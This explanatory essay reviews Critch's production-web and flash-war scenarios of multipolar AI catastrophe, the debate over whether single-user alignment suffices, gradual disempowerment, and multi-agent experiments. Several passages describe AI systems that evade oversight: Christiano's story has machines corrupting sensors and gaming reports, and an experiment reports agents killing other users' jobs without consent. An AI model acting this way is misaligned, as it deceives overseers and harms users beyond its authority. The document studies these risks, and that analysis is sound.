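Each company's objective can be loosely described as maximising production, but it is actually a large, opaque set of parameters that earlier training tuned for productive business practices. The companies switch to digital currencies because human-run banks are too slow, which leaves auditors without a paper trail. Even the companies' boards can't tell whether the companies are serving humanity or only appeasing it. The courts are little help, because antitrust cases depend on showing that consumers are worse off, and consumers are getting bargains. By the time people agree that something is wrong, they depend on the companies' facilities, which are too widespread and well defended to shut down. The companies gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and atmospheric oxygen, which machines can do without, until humans can no longer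 survive.

Critch then varies the story. In that first version (1a), companies automate management before engineering, while in version 1b they begin with coding assistants and automate engineers before managers. In version 1c, some banks keep up by automating themselves, and regulators demand detailed reports on what the companies spend and why. But some countries relax their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries must follow or lose significance, and governments find that they can't shut the web down without a civil war against the companies and the people who depend on them. In all three versions, automation increases, human control shrinks and people eventually die out. In a fourth, much faster version, software organisations trade in a digital currency and begin covering the Earth with factories early in their second year.

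In Critch's account, competitive pressure to produce keeps the process on course. He compares this pressure to a control loop, a mechanism that corrects departures from a set course, as a thermostat does when a room cools. A company that keeps its human managers loses business to one that doesn't, and if one country protects human-run banking, the automated companies grow somewhere else. The risk is structural by Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test, because replacing any one participant would barely change it. Critch credits their idea of structural risk but thinks they paid too little attention to the loops that keep a bad structure in place.

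Critch also credited Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger. In "Ascended Economy?" (Slate Star Codex, 2016), Alexander imagined economic activity gradually losing all connection to human control. His example is a battery company that replaces its inventor with a design algorithm, its employees with robots and its chief executive with business-running software. Each replacement increases profits but removes someone who may have wanted something besides profit. In "Meditations on Moloch" (2014), Alexander had asked who perpetuates a system that everyone hates. His answer was "Moloch", a figure representing the system itself rather than anyone in it. Critch built on this by stressing that different actors can carry out the steps without changing the result.

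The different versions of the production web illustrate this robustness but don't test it, because they all assume that faster and more automated companies win. One reviewer, who makes everyone they mentor study the post, called this assumption its main imperfection, since large companies can stay inefficient for a long time and customers may turn against automation. The reviewer expected that more work on the scenarios could deal with most such factors. Critch himself cited policy research on AI companies' safety standards, which stressed that races to the top and to the middle also have historical precedents, and that competition is likely to work differently across industries.

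Another reader liked the post but wanted a study of a single RAAP, including its causes and the empirical evidence that it exists. The post has no such study. Critch suggested that readers who can easily imagine the stories probably find the market forces behind them realistic, but that is an appeal to intuition. A proper case would need to show that the outcome in a real industry stayed much the same even when participants changed roles or tried to resist.

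### The flash war

Critch's other main story is about deterrence. Two countries each use AI to monitor the other's weapons, and each threatens to annihilate the other if it detects an attack. In one version, the systems retaliate automatically, and a malfunction starts a war that kills everyone. In the other, teams of people watch the systems' output and have public orders to retaliate if they see an attack. A malfunction misinforms one of the teams, and the war starts anyway.

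Better sensors would make both versions less likely. Suppose each country's system has a 1% chance every year of raising a false alarm that starts the war. Over 50 years, the chance of war from the two systems together is about 63%. If sensors become ten times more reliable, it falls to about 10%, but the cumulative chance keeps rising for as long as both countries maintain their threats. The remaining cause is that countries that distrust each other and have no way to de-escalate answer major threats with major threats. Critch accepted that the war could also be called an accident, and thought the two descriptions suggested complementary ways to prevent it.

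The understanding that Trump and Xi reportedly reached in Shenzhen would move the world from the automatic version to the one with human monitors. That could matter more than the story implies, because the version with monitors ends in war only if the people on duty believe the system and follow their orders. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged a warning of incoming American missiles to be a false alarm and reported it as one. Critch did allow that slower wars give people more chances to intervene.

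### Two remedies, one of them neglected

Critch proposed two remedies, each based on a different explanation of the same disaster. One explanation is that many agents each contributed to it, which suggests giving all of them strong preferences against pushing humans aside or wiping them out. The other is that competition gradually excluded humans from control, which suggests easing the pressure to a tolerable level and helping companies and countries find more cooperative ways to deal with one another. He considered both remedies valuable and "arguably necessary". He did not say what level of pressure would be tolerable, and he deliberately wrote about problems before solutions. Some critics, including Christiano, replied that the production web could hardly happen unless the first remedy had already failed.

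Critch complained that technical researchers who worried about extinction were neglecting the second remedy. Most attention to it came from the humanities and social sciences, while many AI researchers who studied group behaviour, for example by training several AI systems together, were not working on existential risk. He welcomed "Open Problems in Cooperative AI" (2020), which Dafoe wrote with DeepMind researchers, as a rare exception. A commenter thought Critch's complaint was unfair to the safety community, and Critch agreed that he should have asked for more communication between the two groups instead of implying that only outsiders thought about such processes. Technical interest has since grown, with work such as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) on AI agents that operate across organisational boundaries.

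Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the RAAP concept, gave a more institutional account of it in a comment as tkgilbert. On his reading, "agent-agnostic" means that roles, such as producer and consumer, explain the important decisions better than the identities of particular firms do. An analyst should therefore ask whether a market has monopolies or unions, how regulation fits in, and whether companies are likely to capture the regulators. Gilbert thought the most likely route to multipolar failure was a market failure that might require new grounds for antitrust action against AI firms. Such grounds would address the point in the production web story where the courts can find no harm to consumers. But antitrust action doesn't fit easily with Critch's wish to reduce competitive pressure, since it usually tries to increase competition.

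In later versions, Critch said more about how people lose the power to intervene. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes robots that gain legal rights, join the workforce as legal persons and come to outnumber human voters. Landowners then find solar panels more profitable than crops, and most people starve, although nobody set out to kill them. This scenario addresses part of the gap in ARCHES, because humans lose their political power along with their place in trade.

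Critch had by then estimated the probability of this kind of outcome, which he called industrial dehumanization. In *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), he gave a 44% probability to a path to extinction that falls between 2030 and 2040, with the last humans dying in the following decade. He thought the most likely route was the gradual automation of enough industries to sustain an economy without people. A commenter on the post doubted that such a slow process would be the cause of extinction. If people had solved the problem of controlling AI, the commenter argued, technology powerful enough to automate all of industry would be more likely to cause extinction quickly, through deliberate or accidental use.

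## Would aligning each AI with its user be enough? (the dispute from 2021 to 2026)

When Critch published the production web story on 31 March 2021, several alignment researchers objected, asking why the owners would end up dead if each company's AI really served them. The argument that followed in the comments was about single/single alignment, meaning intent alignment between one AI system and its user. Critch thought even good single/single alignment would leave a large risk, while his critics thought it would remove most of the risk.

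### The check-in game

Critch expected competition to make company boards loosen their own control. In his account, an AI chief executive at first meets the board for regular "alignment check-ins", where the directors correct its course. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to act without them. The AI warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, and the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the others would stop loosening control, but none manages to arrange it.

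In an invented example, the boards of two companies each choose whether to keep or drop their check-ins. The numbers stand for how well each company's shareholders do, with company A's listed first.

| | B keeps check-ins | B drops check-ins |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps check-ins** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A drops check-ins** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A's shareholders gain a point if A drops its check-ins, whatever B does. B's board is in the same position, so both companies drop them and get 1 each, instead of the 3 each they would get if both kept them. An AI that served A's board faithfully would recommend dropping the check-ins unless it could broker a binding deal. A contract that took two points from any company that dropped them would be enough, because dropping them would then bring 2 instead of 3 if the other company kept its check-ins, and −1 instead of 0 if it didn't. Critch mentioned antitrust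 law as one obstacle to such deals. Competitors who agree to slow down together can look like a cartel.

### Why would an aligned company harm its owners?

Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, replied that the AI systems in the production web were not aligned with their owners. She accepted that AI systems serving different users might get stuck in an outcome worse for all of them. But she thought that people could ask aligned AI to design more cooperative successors, and that even uncooperative systems would have a reason to change if they saw a small chance that their peers would too.

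Christiano argued that an aligned company would also automate fully, join the same web of trade and produce about as efficiently as any other, but would spend the proceeds on what its shareholders wanted. If food or oxygen ran short, its AI would work as hard to secure them as it had to build factories. The AI would also tell the board where things were heading and seek a deal with other companies, because the ending of Critch's story would be a disaster for any AI that cares about its owners.

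Critch answered that he was treating alignment as a matter of degree, and that boards would give up some of it for speed. He thought it unsafe to treat numbers very close to 1 as if they were 1, because 0.9999 raised to the millionth power is nowhere near 1 (it is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴). That figure is the chance that a million systems all avoid disaster only if each has an independent 0.01% chance of failing and any single failure is fatal. If the systems tend to fail together, the chance that they all work could be close to 0.9999. The same calculation could describe control shrinking by 0.01% at each of a million steps, but only if none of it is ever regained. Critch recognised that Christiano might expect well-aligned systems to correct their own remaining flaws, but he doubted that this would happen except very close to perfect alignment.

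Christiano's central examples of misalignment include an AI that keeps its board content from day to day while drifting away from what the board really wants, and one that takes people's property and won't give it back when asked. The disagreement is therefore partly about what "misalignment" means. But Critch's story also doesn't explain why a faithful AI would ignore new instructions once the shareholders noticed the damage. The check-in game explains only why boards would give up control and be worse off for it.

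### The price of keeping human values

Christiano also thought that competition was too weak to squeeze out people who cared about something besides growth. He compared someone who saves 95% of their income with an economy that saves 99% on average. He estimated that the person's share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold.

If growth is simply proportional to saving, the loss is smaller. The person's wealth grows by a factor of 10,000 to the power 95/99, or about 6,900, so they keep about 69% of their original share. The result depends heavily on how much slower their wealth grows than the average:

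| Growth rate compared with the average | Growth in own wealth | Original share kept |
|---|---|---|
| 4% slower (saving 95% instead of 99%) | 6,900-fold | 69% |
| 10% slower | 4,000-fold | 40% |
| 50% slower | 100-fold | 1% |

Even in the last row, people end up 100 times richer than they started, so a shrinking share isn't deadly in itself, but it becomes deadly if whoever owns the other 99% can take the remaining 1%. Christiano named insecure property rights and war between faster and slower savers as the most obvious ways such competition could do harm.

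Critch agreed that supporting humans would be only a small handicap in the long run, but he expected it to matter early on. He imagined two cultures that both want to preserve human values. In one, a subculture devoted to efficient business makes the whole culture more productive, too gradually to alarm the leaders on either side. The other culture then copies it to keep up. Critch added that the production-minded parts of rival societies might cooperate with each other better than the societies as a whole, because simple goals are easier to share.

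Christiano asked for an example. He argued that if American widget makers gave their know-how to Chinese ones, they would do worse than American firms that charged for it, so competition would eliminate the cooperation Critch described. Critch replied that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both gained. But any two self-interested firms might do that, including firms that served their shareholders perfectly, so this part of Critch's case remained an assertion.

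### Governments with honest advisers

Carl Shulman doubted that governments would let such a race continue. He pointed out that the United States, its NATO allies and Japan together produced more than $40 trillion a year and China more than $14 trillion, out of a world total of over $130 trillion. These powers already regulate companies, and even invade small countries, for reasons much less serious than human extinction. If their AI advisers were honest, they would tell leaders that an unregulated race would kill them along with everyone else. A handful of governments could then force a slowdown and afford its cost. Shulman thought their motive would be closer to the one for avoiding nuclear war, which threatens leaders personally, than to the weaker one for limiting climate change. He accepted that this could change if AI let tiny firms and countries match the superpowers before anyone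 could prevent it.

Another commenter replied with a version of the flash war in which everybody means well. Leaders hand military decisions to systems that they wrongly believe are good at bargaining with an enemy. The systems are overconfident too, and in good faith they persuade the leaders to adopt hair-trigger threats. Shulman doubted that AI powerful enough to be given this role would be so bad at forecasting the danger. The commenter answered that leaders might see the systems excel at other tasks and assume they were good at this one too, as governments have trusted overconfident military bureaucracies before. The example shows that good intentions aren't enough, but it requires a system that excels in most fields and badly overestimates its ability to bargain with an enemy.

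Critch put the chance of a race to the bottom this century at 10% or more, meaning that two or more cultures would gradually give up control over their technology until humanity died out against its will. He gave about 3% to a unipolar takeover. Both figures were well below what he would have said three years earlier, because computer scientists had begun to discuss such outcomes and governments were pressing to regulate the industry. Shulman noted that a race could also end in a rebellion by misaligned AI systems from several companies. The 10% therefore covers more than the disputed case, in which each system serves its own user. Shulman thought reasonably good single/single alignment would remove most of the risk.

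Critch's 2024 estimate for industrial dehumanization is much higher than the 2021 figure, which suggests that the exchange did not reassure him, although the two estimates are for different events.

### A similar ending with misaligned machines

Critch's post prompted Christiano to publish his own failure story in April 2021. In it, AI systems run the factories, the investments and the army, and people can judge them only by results. The early failures are small. A financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme, and in a war game the drones let the enemy take a city as long as the reports from it still look good. People respond by penalising fraud discovered later and by adding more cameras, auditors and satellites. This works for years, until the machines corrupt the sensors so that the records show a perfect world while the humans are dead or powerless.

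The plot builds on the proxies in "What Failure Looks Like" and resembles the production web, with a society that can't follow its own economy and is afraid to stop it alone. But when Critch asked which machines were misaligned, Christiano said they all were. Each searches for plans that people will approve of in hindsight, without aiming to give people what they want. He stressed that this was not a story in which helpful machines fail because of how they interact.

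Rohin Shah, who summarised both stories for a newsletter, thought each required failures of both alignment and coordination, and that fixing either one would make both stories implausible. Critch agreed. By the end, he and Christiano differed mainly over what new researchers should work on. Critch wanted more of them to work on cooperation, because companies already had strong reasons to make AI do what they wanted. Christiano replied that in Critch's own story the companies try to make AI do what they want and fail.

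### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and four co-authors, including Krueger, gave the argument a broader basis in *Position* (2025), the conference version of a paper better known as "Gradual Disempowerment". They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they depend on people. A government needs workers to tax and officials to carry out its orders, and a company needs staff and customers. This dependence keeps institutions roughly in line with human interests even where votes and consumer choice are weak. As AI replaces human labour and thought, institutions lose a reason to serve people. The effects can reinforce each other, because economic power shapes culture and politics, and cultural change alters how people vote and spend. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose their influence, in effect irreversibly, without any sudden takeover.

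The most developed critique is *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* by Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could concentrate power. Davidson argued that the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment depend on either misaligned AI or a few humans seizing power. He guessed that it was a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a misalignment catastrophe. In his view, people who lost their wages could still have AI invest for them, and governments could tax AI systems' earnings. He also thought that handing decisions to aligned AI might be a great improvement, given how selfish and incompetent humans can be.

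Kulveit replied that the danger lies in whom the AI is aligned with. A tax office's AI would serve the tax office, and institutions are less loyal to those they nominally serve than they appear. Britain's revenue service still collects money in the king's name, but the king has little say in how the government uses it. Someone else pointed out that kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I and Louis XVI were beheaded, and James II was overthrown. The history of monarchy therefore supports the idea that rulers can keep formal authority without real power, but it fits a violent takeover better than a slow and unnoticed one.

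Another of the paper's authors objected that Davidson had examined the economy, culture and the state one at a time, when the worry was that they would fail together. Davidson conceded part of this, accepting that ordinary competition could push people to hand control to misaligned AI, but he thought this described the danger better than "gradual disempowerment" did. The co-author's main concern was similar. Even if somebody knew how to align AI, the safe version might perform so much worse that competitors would refuse to use it.

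This brings back the question of how large the handicap is. A defender of the paper imagined two teams of humans and AI, of which only the more powerful survives the week. One team insists that its humans stay in charge, and the defender predicted that it would lose. A critic replied with a less drastic model. Suppose a careful company is equally likely to be anywhere from three months behind a careless one to three months ahead, and the winner takes everything. If the careful company stops for one month to work on safety, it still finishes first a third of the time. If that work succeeds half the time, the company wins with its AI under control in one case out of six. If alignment took no extra time and always succeeded, the company would do so in one case out of two.

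That is a large loss, but the critic expected it to happen only once, because aligned systems could then keep their successors aligned. The defender expected the losses to continue, since proving that each new system was safe would still take substantial resources and rivals could skip the proof. A single delay loses a fixed share of the future, while the losses from a permanently slower growth rate compound, as in the last row of the table. Neither side had evidence for how quickly checking would come to require few resources.

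The cost of keeping people alive is unlikely to decide this. In the same discussion, the critic estimated that feeding everyone takes about 1% of world output. Someone objected that supporting everyone at today's level of comfort would take closer to 100%. If the economy grew 10,000-fold, even that would be only 0.01% of the new total. The danger comes before such growth, when people are still expensive to support and may no longer be needed.

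One of the authors, commenting under *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, wrote that even fully aligned personal AI representatives would not necessarily solve important collective action problems, but was "not certain about this". The author thought the answer depended on whether such problems become easier or harder when everyone gets smarter together. If rival states in an arms race each had superb AI diplomats, the diplomats might end the race, or they might compete to be the first to make irrevocable threats.

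### Experiments with groups of AI agents

Researchers have begun to test small versions of this question. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, November 2026) compared a single AI agent with a team of nine, made up of a project manager and eight programmers. All nine ran on the same model, and the experiment covered five of Anthropic's Claude models. One task was to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. The two goals were deliberately incompatible. Treating 27 of the 100 test patients at $4,000 each and discharging the rest at $500 each already averages $1,445 per patient. The agents had to decide which goal to relax.

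With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the team's software caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single agent's software did. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. But greater capability did not reliably widen the gap. When the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models.

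Srinivasan and colleagues traced much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in groups to leave a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software, to notice that it missed patients or to try to fix it. Differences in these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the sepsis gap, but the link was much weaker in the news task. Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety for the whole system and have the manager write down the safety requirements first.

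These agents all worked towards the same goals, so the study shows that well-behaved agents can behave worse as a group even without competition. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, came closer to Critch's case by giving each agent its own user. They built 77 scenarios in which users compete for something scarce, such as computing time or clinic appointments, and compared teams of these agents to a single coordinator that served everyone. They normally ran each scenario 20 times per arrangement.

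In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible result. Separate agents achieved 30% when they could message each other and 7% when they could not. Many agents in the larger groups never acted. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share that acted fell from 66% in groups of four to 10% in groups of sixteen. Agents running on GPT and Qwen models killed or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Runs with such interference usually scored higher overall, so a better result for the group could be worse for a user whose job was killed.

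Agents sometimes did better with less communication. At a fully booked clinic, Opus 5 agents that had shared patient notes but no direct messages found timely appointments for urgent patients, and rebooked the patients they displaced, in 81% of cases. Agents that also had direct messages succeeded in 69.5%. Clear instructions worked better than either arrangement. When Paliskara and colleagues told the agents to book urgent patients the same day, act on information from relatives and finish the booking before ending the call, success rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%.

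Both studies are evidence against the assumption that good individual agents automatically make a good group. They give less support to Critch's claim about competition, because many of the failures came from inattention, missed messages and unclear responsibility, which simple rules could often fix. But in an economy, somebody would have to impose those rules on rivals who might gain by ignoring them. Real companies also have prices, contracts and courts, which could make coordination easier than it was for these agents. No agent in either study could reinvest its gains, outgrow more careful competitors and put itself beyond human control, so the experiments can't measure the handicap in the growth calculation.
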